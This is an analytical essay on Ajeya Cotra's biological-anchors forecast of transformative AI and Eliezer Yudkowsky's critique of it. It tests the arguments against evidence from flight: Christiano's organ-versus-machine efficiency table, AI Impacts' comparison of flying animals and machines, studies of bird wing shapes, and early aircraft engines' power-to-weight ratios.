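Karnofsky argues that computation has roughly these properties and electrical power does not. More power is useful to an AI mainly because it allows more computation, so computation is the better measure. He also thinks there is more reason to expect programmers to roughly match the brain in how well they use computation than to expect chip designers to match it in how well they use energy.

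These patterns in the evidence are much weaker than a law of physics. The insect comparison is particularly weak. Cotra judged that AlphaStar, which runs on about as much computation as a honeybee's brain, seemed about as impressive as a honeybee, and Astral Codex Ten reasonably asks what it is supposed to be impressive at. The improvement with scale is much better established, but only for one family of artificial networks, which does not include brains. Mark Xu, who defended the use of compute trends in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, thought the efficiency of algorithms improves predictably enough to extrapolate. But he conceded that the main difficulty is estimating the requirement in the first place, where a forecaster could go as wrong as someone working in watts.

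### Birds that "magically fly"

Yudkowsky used the example of flight directly 13 years before the essay, in a blog post of 7 December 2008 called "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence". He recalled being told that neural networks are wonderful because they solve problems and nobody has any idea how. He thought this was a bad sign. He wrote that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you understand about flight is that birds somehow "magically fly", and that one needs the concept of lift to see how something could fly without being exactly like a bird. Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted the post in the book of their debate about how suddenly AI would advance.

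AI textbooks had used flight in a similar way. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, credit artificial flight to inventors such as the Wright brothers, who stopped copying birds and started using wind tunnels and studying aerodynamics. They add that aeronautical engineers don't try to build machines that fly so much like pigeons that they fool real ones. *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of another textbook, contrasts an imitator who straps feathers to both arms and jumps with people who look for the principles of flight and end up with both aeroplanes and a science of aerodynamics.

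The textbooks are giving advice about how to do research. Russell and Norvig are explaining why AI researchers have spent little effort on passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse so much like a person that a judge can't tell the difference. This advice doesn't directly challenge Cotra's argument, since she doesn't expect anyone to copy a brain. It bears on dates only if we also assume that not knowing the principles was what held everyone up.

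Yudkowsky's remark comes closer to that premise, and readers have disputed it. One reply is that early flyers had much more evidence than the fact that birds fly, and that they made more progress by trying things than by theory. People had watched leaves, arrows, smoke and cloth in the air for thousands of years. The Montgolfier brothers built the first hot-air balloon to carry people while wrongly believing that smoke lifted it.

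However, a balloon is easier to build without a theory than an aeroplane, which can fail in more ways. A balloon needs no engine or wings, and the weight of the basket hanging below the gas bag keeps it upright. The Montgolfiers' success shows that invention can come before understanding, but it doesn't show how much understanding an aeroplane needed.

Machine learning is a more awkward case for Yudkowsky. In *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a discussion of the post four years later, a reader objected that people can build things they don't understand, and that machine learning already produced working algorithms that nobody understood. Since then, developers have built the most capable AI systems by training large networks, without a theory of intelligence comparable to aerodynamics. Yudkowsky had partly allowed for this in 2008, when he granted that copying a brain in detail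 or rerunning natural selection would eventually work, given enough resources. But he sounded very sceptical about building AI from neural networks that nobody understood.

Yudkowsky's 2021 argument is easier to defend, because "knowledge" in it can include know-how. His example is the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. The winning entry in 2007 averaged 107 separate models. A modern researcher would ask why the team didn't train one bigger model, but in 2007 nobody had a standard way to get better results from a model by using much more computation. The knowledge researchers gained over the next decade was mostly a set of techniques they found by experiment, and bigger computers were of limited use without it.

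### Ships the size of the moon

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, expressed the worry about knowledge in a parody. A Victorian scientist wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. The moon travels through space, so he decides that ships will too once they are as big as the moon. Ships reached 100 metres in length around 1843 and 200 metres in 1858 with the launch of the *Great Eastern*, and he cautiously assumes that ship length doubles every 18 years. He puts the moon's diameter at 350 kilometres, which is 1,750 times the length of the *Great Eastern*, or about 10.8 doublings, so he predicts spaceflight in 2052.

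This is Cotra's median year, and Alexander admits he fudged the numbers to hit it. The moon is really about ten times wider, and with the correct figure the Victorian would have to wait until about 2111. Alexander is objecting both that the scientist has chosen a quantity that has nothing to do with spaceflight and that a calculation with enough uncertain numbers in it can produce almost any year.

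Alexander doesn't think the first complaint applies to computation. A programmer with twice the computation can search further or train a larger network, whereas a ship twice as long is no closer to space. With unlimited computation, the programmer could do without understanding altogether, since you could play perfect Go by examining every possible game, or get intelligence by rerunning evolution. Learning how to build AI is then largely a matter of finding ways to do with less computation what is already possible in principle, and Cotra's model has a term for that. Alexander has the Victorian argue in the same way that you could always stand the ship on its end and climb up it into space, and that rocket scientists are only looking for something more efficient.

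Engine power falls between ship length and computation in how far it can make up for missing knowledge. More power makes cruder wings workable, as Kokotajlo argued, but no amount of it keeps an aeroplane level.

The complaint about soft numbers is harder to answer. Kokotajlo later recalled that he put his own beliefs into Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why people don't admit that they start with an intuition and then look for parameters to match it, if the same method gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills it in. Kokotajlo said that playing with the model had changed his intuitions. That may well be true, but it makes the model more an aid to thinking than evidence about the date. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, still maintained that Open Philanthropy had arrived at its timelines invalidly.

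Cotra's use of several anchors doesn't fully answer this. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 post that sides with Yudkowsky, compares her method with back-of-the-envelope estimation. Multiplying five guesses that are each wrong by about a factor of two typically gives a product that is wrong by a factor of four or five, because the errors partly cancel. This works when you know roughly what each number should be. Averaging doesn't help if the process that produces the guesses has little connection to the subject. The post takes the evolution anchor as a sign of this problem, since nematodes make up over 90% of the computation and had little to do with how humans became intelligent. The figure is fine as a ceiling, because counting irrelevant worms only raises it, but it is harder to justify giving it 10% of the weight in a forecast of how much computation AI will actually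 take.

### Karnofsky's reply: a ceiling on the date

Karnofsky thinks most of Yudkowsky's criticism is aimed at an assumption Cotra doesn't make. Yudkowsky says developers won't get to AI by training brain-sized networks with the methods of 2020, and Karnofsky agrees that they probably won't. On his blog Cold Takes, he writes that the model "acts as if" developers will build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error, but that they almost certainly won't. The model estimates the cost of that route because once somebody can afford it, they can take it or something cheaper, which puts a soft upper limit on the date. If algorithms or training methods turn out to be the bottleneck when computation is plentiful, people will have strong incentives and probably decades to fix them.

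Yudkowsky answers that a route sets a latest date for AI only if it would actually produce AI. He doubted that this one would, because he suspected that a scaled-up GPT would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thinks something not too different from GPT would be a strong contender. The general argument about resources can't settle this disagreement, which is about neural networks. Yudkowsky also concedes a tension in his own position. He had been saying both that Cotra's estimate was meaningless and that it was predictably too late, but a meaningless estimate can't be too late. In the dialogue he ends up separating the two claims. He holds that the method gives very little information about dates, and he believes for other reasons that AI will come sooner.

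An engineer in 1890 could have set a similar ceiling by asking when engines would be powerful enough to fly an aircraft with the worst wings anyone had tested. That ceiling would have been sound for lift and thrust, but it would have held for flight as a whole only if someone also solved control by then.

Cotra chose to treat the ceiling as a rough central estimate because she expected errors in both directions. She therefore intended 2052 to be read as roughly the most likely date, and Yudkowsky is entitled to attack it as such.

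One commenter on Karnofsky's reply restated the deeper objection that evolution and human research take different paths through the possible designs, so we can't infer how much computation one needs from how much the other used unless somebody shows that the two are connected. Karnofsky answered that even when two processes are very different, it can be reasonable to guess that the second needs no more computation than the first. This seems right for the evolution anchor, because evolution searches blindly while researchers can copy anything useful they find in the brain. It works less well for the lifetime anchor, because a child starts with a brain that evolution has already designed.

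### Shulman's reply: computation has grown fastest

Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and Yudkowsky's institute, wrote the most popular comment on the 2021 essay. He agrees that AI progress depends on computation, researchers' work and time. But computation has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, and studies that try to separate their effects tend to attribute more of the progress to hardware. More computation also helps researchers find better algorithms, because they can run more experiments. If one input has changed far more than the others, a forecaster should look at it first. Moravec has been accused of plotting hardware because it was easy to plot, but Shulman replies that hardware also changed the most.

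Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that a steady number of researchers still produces a growing stock of ideas. She also asked whether anyone believed that old methods, such as the search technique of older chess programs, could match new ones, such as AlphaGo, with a reasonable amount of extra computation.

Xu answered that more computation improves each algorithm only within a certain range, beyond which the returns fall off steeply. New algorithms are better mainly because their range extends further. If researchers reliably find the next algorithm soon after their computers exceed the current one's range, progress will track hardware growth, even though the hardware would have been no use without the ideas.

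According to Christiano, a team with modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computation. With modern hardware and the old algorithms, it could have won for less than a thousandth of what the winner's computation cost. By that measure, hardware had improved more than software. But if the goal is to play at the standard of 2015, software looks far more important, because the old programs basically can't reach that standard however much computation they get. Both comparisons are fair. Better hardware is the main reason an old task becomes cheaper, but new tasks, such as building the first aeroplane, often become possible because of new ideas.

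If Shulman and Xu are right that knowledge follows hardware with a short lag, Yudkowsky's three quantities are less independent than he suggests. The hardware graph would then be a rough guide to both hardware and knowledge. But it would show only how fast developers are progressing, and a date also depends on how far they have to go. Kosoy pointed out that even on Xu's account, the brain gives only an upper limit, and only if evolution's algorithm is of a kind that people can also find. To get more than a limit, a forecaster would need independent evidence about how efficient evolution's designs are compared with engineers' designs.

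## Biology as a rough measure, corrected by comparing evolved and engineered machines

Kokotajlo takes the biological figure as roughly right, and Yudkowsky thinks it has almost no bearing on the date. A forecaster whose view falls between theirs could start from the brain's computing speed, find out how much better or worse engineered devices usually are than evolved organs at the same job, and multiply by that factor. This method requires the ratio to be fairly similar from one job to the next, but it doesn't require understanding the brain or building machines that work the way organs do. If engineered devices usually need about a hundred times as much energy as the organs they replace, and almost never a million times, then the brain's figure can give a forecaster a roughly correct estimate.

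Cotra's report applies such a correction. Part of the evidence for the size of the correction is a table that Astral Codex Ten credits to Paul Christiano, who looked for problems that both evolution and engineers have solved.

### Kidneys, leaves and cameras

Christiano estimated, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), how far each machine falls short of its biological counterpart.

| Machine | Counterpart | What Christiano compares | Gap in orders of magnitude |
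|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidney | Energy used | 3 worse |
| Artificial heart | Heart | Energy used | 1–2 worse |
| Solar panel | Plant | Share of sunlight captured | 1 better |
| Solar panel | Plant | Time to repay the energy cost of making it | 4 worse |
| Plant for turning electricity into fuel | Liver | Time to repay the energy cost of making it | 2 worse |
| V100, an Nvidia chip used for AI | Brain | FLOP per second per watt | 1–2 worse |
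| V100 | Brain | Energy cost of making it | 4 worse |
| Camera sensor | Eye | Overall performance for the power used | 3–4 worse |
| Moving machines | Moving animals | Energy used | 2 worse |

He concluded that an engineered device typically needs 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as its biological counterpart for the same performance, and that manufacturing adds a further 100- to 10,000-fold gap. He found these gaps surprisingly small and consistent.

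The entries are not very consistent. Even without the three rows about the cost of making things, they range from one order of magnitude better to more than three worse. The remaining six rows average a little under two orders of magnitude worse. That is a usable central figure, but a forecaster who applied it to a seventh job could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

Each entry is also a quick estimate. A dialysis machine draws two or three kilowatts for about ten hours a week, which averages roughly 170 watts. Christiano guessed the kidneys' share of the body's 80 watts from their share of its mass, which gave half a watt and a gap of about 340-fold. But kidneys use around 8% of the body's resting energy, far more than their mass suggests. That is about 6 watts, which reduces the gap to less than thirtyfold.

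The camera entry depends on how the figures are combined. The sensor Christiano picked, a chip from 2003, used about ten times the power of the eye, with a tenth of its resolution in time and a hundredth of its precision. Multiplied together, these differences put the sensor four or five orders of magnitude behind. He subtracted one order of magnitude because the eye doesn't achieve its best figures all at once. For instance, it sees sharply only at the centre of the visual field. He gave no calculation for locomotion, only some figures he wanted to look into. One was that the smallest drone is 40 millimetres across and the smallest flying insect about 0.15 millimetres, or some 300 times smaller. He added that there are better measures of flight than this.

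A more serious problem is that the table covers only jobs engineers had already mastered, while a forecast of transformative AI needs the gap between biology and engineering for a job they haven't yet learned to do. Christiano points out that an artificial organ a hundred times less efficient than the real one would often be useless to a patient, so nobody builds it and there is nothing to compare. Nobody understands many of the liver's functions well enough to copy them, and he worries that this may tend to be true of the hardest things biology does. Yudkowsky could fairly object that an average over successes doesn't account for the knowledge engineers still lack, which he thinks determines when transformative AI arrives.

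### From 10^15 to 10^16

Cotra combined the table with her comparisons between AI systems and animals, such as AlphaStar and the honeybee. The table suggests a penalty of two or three orders of magnitude, while the honeybee comparison suggests AI was doing about as well as nature. She settled on a penalty of one order of magnitude, which raises her central figure from 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain to 10^16 for a transformative model.

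Running a model at 10^16 FLOP per second does not take much hardware. Astral Codex Ten notes that a Japanese supercomputer could already do 10^17, enough to run ten such models if anyone had known how to make one. The penalty affects the forecast more through training. In Cotra's formula for training FLOP, the number of parameters grows in proportion to F, the model's computation per subjective second, and the data grows almost as fast. Multiplying F by 10 therefore multiplies the training requirement by 10^1.8, or about 63. If she had relied on the table alone and used a penalty of 2.5 orders of magnitude, the requirement would have been about 500 times higher still, and at the growth rates in her model the forecast would have been most of a decade later.

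But F should reflect how much a program achieves with each FLOP, and no row in the table measures that. The closest is the row for the V100 chip, which performed about 5 × 10^13 FLOP per second on 300 watts, against an estimated 10^15 on 20 watts for the brain, a 300-fold gap in energy efficiency. Christiano reduced this to about thirtyfold because the chip moves more data for each FLOP and works to a higher precision than the brain seems to need, and because the brain figure may be too high. The result measures how much energy a chip spends on a FLOP, not how many FLOP a program needs to do what the brain does with one, so a chip as energy-efficient as the brain could still run a very wasteful program.

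David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Astral Codex Ten, made a similar objection in early 2026. Scott Alexander reposted it in the blog's *Open Thread 422* and asked whether everyone had missed it. Schneider-Joseph cites Cotra's estimate as about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. He objects that kidneys, leaves and the energy efficiency of a graphics chip had little to do with how good machine-learning algorithms were in 2020, and that the same comparisons would have given a very similar answer 20 years earlier or later.

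The figure of 2.5 matches the middle of Christiano's range, but the penalty in the final model is 1. The objection still applies to any part of the penalty that comes from the table. Schneider-Joseph slightly overstates how little the date matters. According to Christiano's own notes on history, an ordinary processor of 2000 was about three orders of magnitude behind the V100 in FLOP per watt. Digital cameras also improved a great deal, since a one-megapixel model cost $10,000 in 1991. But making the chip row three orders of magnitude worse raises the average of the six running-cost rows by only half an order of magnitude. The improvement also came from better chips, not better algorithms, so he is right on the main point.

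This causes trouble because Cotra treats the corrected figure as the requirement for the algorithms of 2020, and then lowers it as algorithms improve. A forecaster in 2000 could have used the same penalty and the same model, and assumed that algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years. The requirement would have halved eight times by 2020, so the forecaster would expect that year's algorithms to need 1/256 of the computation that Cotra estimated in 2020. At most one of these estimates can be right, and nothing in the table favors either.

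Other parts of the model do depend on the state of the art. Cotra took the relation between network size and training data from networks of the time, and she compared a bee with AlphaStar, then a current system. An error in F also has a limited effect on the forecast date. A tenfold error changes the training requirement 63-fold, but at its recent growth rate, effective compute would increase by that much in less than two years.

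### Two animals and nine machines

Flight is a better test of how an engineering gap changes over time, because the machines span most of a century and all do recognisably the same job. *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares two animals with nine machines, with the aim of learning what to expect of engineered minds from a problem that both evolution and engineers have solved. The study is by AI Impacts, a research group that gathers evidence for forecasts about AI, and its main author was Ronny Fernandez.

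The group chose its cases informally. It began with the Boeing 747-400 and two long-distance fliers with very different bodies, the wandering albatross and the monarch butterfly. When these three were surprisingly close on one of the measures, the group looked for machines designed to save fuel. It found the *Gossamer Albatross*, a pedal-powered aircraft that crossed the English Channel, and the *Spirit of Butts' Farm*, a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel. It also added paramotors, which are paragliders with a propeller on the pilot's back, and several more aeroplanes "for reasons that are now obscure". Very small drones might have done well, but the group found no data on them.

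The study estimates how far each animal or machine travels per unit of energy from fuel or food. The paramotor's figure comes from a record distance flight on a limited supply of fuel. A second score multiplies the distance per unit of energy by the flyer's mass. Where the inputs were uncertain, the study gives an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate, which always differ by less than a factor of ten. For example, an airliner is much heavier at takeoff than at landing, and published estimates differ on how much energy a monarch butterfly spends on different kinds of flight.

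Some of the underlying biological data come from fairly makeshift experiments. According to *Flights of wonder*, the short post that announced the results, researchers in 1979 estimated how monarch butterflies glide by weighting dead ones with plasticine and throwing them across a room.

| Flyer | Mass × distance per unit of energy (kg·m per joule) | Distance per unit of energy (metres per kilojoule) |
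|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 240 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus A320 | 0.33–0.61 | 0.0078 |
| P-51 Mustang | 0.25–0.50 | 0.073–0.092 |
| *Gossamer Albatross* | 0.19–0.46 | 2–4.6 |
| Vickers Vimy | 0.081–0.25 | 0.025–0.05 |
| *Spirit of Butts' Farm* | 0.086–0.16 | 32 |
| Paramotor | 0.058–0.10 | 0.36 |
| Wright Model B | 0.036–0.12 | 0.10–0.21 |
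| Wright Flyer | 0.022–0.061 | 0.08–0.18 |

*Flights of wonder* sums up its comparison of flying animals and machines with "Evolution mostly won." Measured by mass times distance per kilojoule, the albatross beat the best machine, the 747, by a factor of 2 to 8. The low end compares the lowest estimate for the albatross with the highest for the 747, and the high end does the reverse. Four of the machines beat the butterfly on middle estimates. Measured by distance alone, both animals beat every machine, and the butterfly went 3,000 to 20,000 times as far on a kilojoule as the *Spirit of Butts' Farm*.

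AI Impacts calls this weak evidence about the best evolution or engineering could achieve, because the sample is small and none of the entries was built or evolved purely to score well. The results date from 2020, and AI Impacts has since added the Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered drone, to the cases on its wiki.

### Why the answer depends on the measure

Evolution's lead is less than tenfold on one measure and more than a thousandfold on the other, and the physics of level flight explains why. An aircraft of mass m must overcome a drag of m g / (L/D), and the work this takes per metre is equal to the drag. If a fraction e of the energy in its fuel or food ends up as useful work against drag, then:

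distance per joule = e × (L/D) / (m g)

mass × distance per joule = e × (L/D) / g

Distance per joule falls as mass rises, so the measure favors small flyers. By the study's figures, a monarch weighs about 0.6 grams and a 747 about 300 tonnes, a ratio of 500 million. This difference in mass accounts for nearly all of the eight orders of magnitude between the top and the bottom of the table. The albatross weighs more than the *Spirit of Butts' Farm* and flies farther per joule, but by a factor of less than eight.

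Mass cancels out of the second measure, which leaves only the lift-to-drag ratio and the fraction e, which describes how well the flyer converts its energy. Even the best sailplanes have a lift-to-drag ratio of only about 60 or 70, and e can't exceed one when the flyer supplies all of its own energy. These limits explain the narrow spread of AI Impacts' results. AI Impacts had suspected that the spread had some natural reason, and that a more determined effort wouldn't do much better.

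The formula also shows that the albatross owes its lead to the wind. Its middle score of 2.2 implies that e × L/D is about 22. An albatross has a lift-to-drag ratio of around 20, so it would have to turn more than all of its food energy into useful work, but muscle converts only about a fifth or a quarter. The bird gets the rest by climbing and diving through layers of air that move at different speeds, and the study counts only the energy in its food. If the bird had to supply all of the energy itself, its score would be about 0.4 or 0.5, around the same as an airliner's. By the same check, the 747's score implies that e × L/D is about 6, roughly what good wings and jet engines should give.

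On this measure, the albatross beats airliners mainly because it draws energy from moving air and they don't. That is an advantage if the measure is how much food the bird needs, but people also know how to use moving air. Sailplane pilots have flown well over a thousand kilometres this way without an engine. They are missing from the table because the study covers only self-powered flight.

Neither measure includes speed or payload. A 747 cruises at about 900 km/h with some 400 people on board, while an albatross flies at around 55 km/h and carries little more than a meal for its chick. If we multiply mass times distance per joule by speed, the airliner's result is four or five times the albatross's. Some tasks, such as carrying a person across an ocean, are beyond any animal.

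A forecaster who wants a correction factor has to say what the job is before measuring the gap between evolved and engineered machines. For flight, this is easy in hindsight, because we know that people wanted to carry passengers and cargo quickly. It would have been harder in 1890, when someone might reasonably have hoped for a machine that soared like an albatross. For AI, the job could be matching a person at one task, matching a person at everything or doing research faster than any person could. Each might have a different correction factor, because a brain learns from little data on 20 watts, while a data centre can run many copies of a model at once.

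The machines in the table also improved greatly. The Wright Flyer's middle score is about 50 times worse than the albatross's, or 1.7 orders of magnitude, while the 747's is less than four times worse. An engineer in 1890 who used Christiano's rule of thumb of two or three orders of magnitude would have been slightly too pessimistic about how much fuel the first aeroplane would burn. The method does fairly well here, but it wouldn't have predicted when that aeroplane would fly, because an aeroplane can waste most of its fuel and still stay up.

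### Wings that are good enough

The ratio of a machine's performance to an animal's is a good measure of the machine only if animals are a consistent standard. If some organs are close to perfect and others are mediocre, engineers will seem worse at copying the near-perfect ones even when they are equally skilled at both.

Walters, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical morphospace reveals mixed optimisation of the avian wing planform*, tested how close bird wings come to the best possible shapes. They traced the outlines of 1,139 spread wings from 36 of the 41 living orders of birds, and described each outline with a mathematical formula. By varying the formula, they generated an even grid of 506 artificial wings, covering every shape in the sample and a margin of 20% beyond it. They discarded 75 whose outlines crossed themselves, then scored the rest on four properties:

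- **Aspect ratio:** how long the wing is for its breadth, which indicates how cheaply a bird can travel.
- **Second moment of area:** how much of the wing's area lies towards the tip, which indicates how tightly a bird can turn.
- **Pitch agility:** how readily the wing becomes unstable when it tilts, which lets a bird begin a sudden manoeuvre.
- **Tip angle:** how pointed the wing is. Pointed tips reduce drag, and broad ones give more lift for a fast takeoff.

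They placed the real birds on the grid only after that. A shape that no bird has could rank first, whereas most studies of this kind compare birds with one another, so the best bird in the sample is the standard.

No bird came near the best aspect ratio for energy-efficient travel, and the closest were only about halfway up the slope towards it. Albatrosses and other birds that soar over the sea were on average about 65% similar to the ideal. When the researchers allowed for the need to manoeuvre by scoring turning and pointed tips together, that average fell to about 60%. Hummingbirds came within a few per cent of the best shapes for agile flight, and birds that catch insects in the air were over 90% similar to their ideal. Penguins also scored well, although they fly only under water. Many birds, mostly passerines, which include sparrows and crows, were not the best shape for anything the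 study measured. In the University of Bristol's news release *Most birds have not evolved optimal wing-shapes for flight, study finds*, the lead author Benton Walters says that for many birds "good enough is good enough when it comes to flight".

Insects may be similar. *Morphological constraints in hymenopteran forewings limit flight efficiency optimization* (Fadel, Milla Carmona and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to 298 forewings of bees, wasps, ants and sawflies. The best artificial wings had large round tips and combined low drag with high lift and resistance to breaking. The real wings clustered around moderate performance.

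The albatross's 65% rates the bird's outline on a scale for aspect ratio. It doesn't mean that the bird wastes a third of its energy, and the researchers didn't test how much energy any bird uses. The scale doesn't account for body size, or for how heavy and strong a very long, thin wing would have to be. It also treats every wing as flat and fully spread, which underrates condors and other birds that reduce drag by spreading the feathers at their wingtips. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from the bird's other needs. An albatross, for example, has to land to nest, and it already has trouble taking off without wind.

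Even so, the study gives a reason to doubt that one correction factor fits every organ. Evolution seems to have come closest to the ideal in animals such as hummingbirds, whose way of life depends on a demanding kind of flight. A brain uses 20 of the body's 80 watts or so, which suggests strong pressure to save energy, but this doesn't show how well it uses each unit of computation. Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher who commented on Yudkowsky's essay, thinks the brain is about as efficient as physics allows a practical computer to be, while Yudkowsky thinks engineers have plenty of room to improve on it.

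### When biology sets an upper limit

If engineers can improve on evolution, a biological figure might work better as an upper limit on the computation they need than as a central estimate. The brain shows that a certain amount of computation is enough for human intelligence, so engineers should not need more than that once they know how to use it. In a discussion with Xu under Yudkowsky's essay, Kosoy worked out when this reasoning holds.

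If Xu is right that new algorithms soon follow better hardware, then at any time researchers have roughly the best algorithm for the computation available. They will match the brain when they reach its amount of computation, or sooner if the brain's algorithm is not the best for that amount. The brain's computation is therefore an upper limit on how much they need.

Kosoy noted that the limit fails if evolution found a kind of algorithm that people can't discover. Researchers could then have as much computation as the brain and still fail to match its abilities.

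The engineering record gives some reason to doubt that biology sets a strict upper limit on what a working machine needs. In most rows of Christiano's table, engineers have had as much energy as they wanted for decades, yet their machines still need far more of it than the corresponding organ does. The Wright Flyer used about 50 times as much energy as an albatross to move a kilogram one metre. The limit may still hold in the long run, after engineers have learned all they can from evolution, but forecasters usually ask about the first machine that works.

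Kosoy also asked which biological quantity is supposed to be the limit. Computers passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive. As Kosoy understood Cotra's report, the lifetime anchor was about one order of magnitude above the largest models of the time. By that anchor, AI should arrive well before the 2050s if researchers find the right algorithm soon after they get the hardware. The evolution anchor gives a much later date. Someone who believes in an upper limit but doesn't know which quantity sets it is left with dates ranging from the past to the next century.

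Kosoy didn't see how Xu's view could support Cotra's neural-network anchors, since the anchors assume modern methods and, on Xu's account, researchers will at some point switch to others. The computing needs of those other methods might grow with size in a completely different way.

Xu replied that a forecaster can express everything in 2020 FLOP. Better algorithms make each later FLOP worth some number of 2020 FLOP, and that number grows fairly smoothly, even when researchers change methods. Kosoy asked what this unit means if 2020 algorithms would need an astronomical amount of computation to produce transformative AI. Kokotajlo said that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough even with 2020 methods, and that Cotra gave this about a 50% chance. Kosoy answered that the question was about what the unit means, not how many units AI would need.

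Kosoy's question is a good one, but Kokotajlo's number partly answers it. The unit makes sense as long as the old methods would have worked with some amount of computation. Whether such an amount exists, and whether it is anywhere near 10^35, depends on how far neural networks can scale, which we can't determine by comparing engines with muscles or cameras with eyes.

Evolution can set an upper limit on the computation engineers need to find a design, even if it makes sense to apply a tenfold penalty to the computation their finished mind performs each second. Cotra mainly uses the evolution anchor as a limit of this kind. Evolution produced very efficient designs through an enormous amount of trial and error, whereas engineers search far less and accept a product that is less efficient to run. The Wright Flyer was about 50 times less efficient than an albatross, but two brothers developed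 it in a few years, while evolution took many millions of years to produce the albatross.

Cotra's ceiling of 10^41 FLOP may be too low for anyone who really had to rerun evolution, because it covers only what nervous systems did. The animals also needed a world to live in, with weather, food and predators, and simulating that in enough detail for intelligence to be useful could take many orders of magnitude more computation. Developers avoid most of this computation by training on things that already exist, such as text that people have written, and a simple simulated world may be enough for much of the rest. The figure works as a ceiling only if machines can learn from substitutes like these, which need much less computation, what our ancestors learned from the real world.

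## Did powered flight have to wait for light engines?

Kokotajlo's claim about engines is easier to test than a comparison of kidneys with dialysis machines, because the builders of early aircraft engines weighed them and measured their power. The claim is true only if engines first matched bird muscle in power for their weight not long before 1903.

### What counts as the engine

The power-to-weight ratio of a single engine can vary sixfold depending on which parts are included in its weight. Hiram Maxim built a steam-powered flying machine in England in the early 1890s. Its two engines weighed about 141 kg each and together delivered about 363 horsepower, or around 960 watts per kilogram. But a steam engine also needs a boiler. Maxim's *Natural and Artificial Flight* gives 6 pounds per horsepower for the engine and boiler, or about 270 W/kg. Adding the burner's gas generator, the pumps,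 the condenser and the water raises the weight to 11 pounds per horsepower, or about 150 W/kg.

Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, powered his full-sized aircraft, the Aerodrome, with a petrol engine built by his assistant Charles Manly. *Langley Memoir on Mechanical Flight* (Langley and Manly, 1911) lists the weight of nearly every part. The bare engine weighed 56 kg. Flywheels, ignition, radiator, cooling water and an empty fuel tank brought the total to 94 kg. In three separate tests it ran for ten hours at 52.4 horsepower, with one short stop for oil and batteries.

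Sources give different weights for the engine that the Wright brothers flew in 1903. *1903 Engine* gives 12 horsepower and 180 pounds, or 110 W/kg. *1903 Wright Flyer Specifications* gives the same power but only 152 pounds, plus 18 for the magneto that supplied the spark. Museums Victoria gives 140 pounds including the flywheel, and a little over 11 horsepower. Hobbs (1971), in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design*, warns that quoted weights for Wright engines sometimes include accessories, and often the whole power plant with radiator, water and fuel. The power is more certain, because Orville Wright later turned the same propellers with an engine of known output and calculated that the 1903 engine had delivered 12.05 horsepower. The engine's power-to-weight ratio was therefore somewhere between 110 and 140 W/kg.

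The Wrights' later engine, the Vertical Four, is an example of a good engine from about 1908. Centennial of Flight's *In Depth* lists it at 35 horsepower and 180 pounds without fluids.

| Engine | What the weight includes | Power (kW) | Weight (kg) | W/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxim, 1894 | Engines only | 271 | 281 | 960 |
| Maxim, 1894 | Engines and boiler | 271 | 990 | 270 |
| Maxim, 1894 | Whole power plant, with water | 271 | 1,810 | 150 |
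| Langley, 1903 | Engine only | 39 | 56 | 690 |
| Langley, 1903 | Whole power plant, with water | 39 | 94 | 415 |
| Wright, 1903 | Engine, at the lowest and highest usual weights | 9 | 64–82 | 110–140 |
| Wright Vertical Four, about 1908 | Engine, without fluids | 26 | 82 | 320 |

Muscle turns fuel into motion by itself, so the fair comparison is with a petrol engine, or a steam engine including its boiler. Figures for muscle leave out the heart and lungs, which do roughly the same job as an engine's pumps and radiator.

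### When engines caught up with muscle

Kokotajlo's graph has a single bar for bird muscle, but a bird's muscles deliver several times as much power in a take-off as they can sustain in level flight. Physiologists have measured the force in pigeons and starlings by gluing a strain gauge to the wing bone that the main flight muscle pulls on. For hummingbirds and quail, they have mostly calculated the power from film of the wings and body. Some of the differences in power between species may therefore come from the methods.

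| Bird | What it is doing | Approximate W per kg of flight muscle |
|---|---|---|
| Pigeon | Level flight | 50–70 |
| Starling | Fast level flight | 100 |
| Hummingbird | Hovering | 100 |
| Pigeon | Taking off | 120 |
| Hummingbird | Lifting the heaviest load it can, for under a second | 200 |
| Quail | Taking off | 390 |

If the standard is sustained power, about 50 to 100 W/kg, engines reached it by the early 1890s. In 1892 the Australian inventor Lawrence Hargrave had a model steam engine that gave about 86 W/kg, counting the weight of its boiler, fuel and water. Two years later, Maxim's complete power plant exceeded every sustained figure in the table. So did the small steam plant of Langley's model aircraft, which, according to *The “Air-Runners”*, produced 1.1 horsepower from 6.4 pounds by 1894 (about 280 W/kg).

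Engines matched the power-to-weight standard set by a quail's take-off about a decade later. Manly's engine passed it in early 1902, when it ran at up to 40 horsepower, or 530 W/kg for the bare engine. Counting the radiator and water, it only just passed at full power in 1903. The Wrights' Vertical Four still fell short in 1908.

The date of muscle parity therefore varies by more than 15 years, depending on the bird's activity, the engine and the parts included. Sustained power seems the better standard, because an aeroplane must maintain its power throughout the flight and can gather speed along the ground before takeoff. By that standard, parity came about a decade before the Wrights flew. That is longer than the few years that Shorty allowed for working out the details, but not the several decades that would defeat Kokotajlo's argument.

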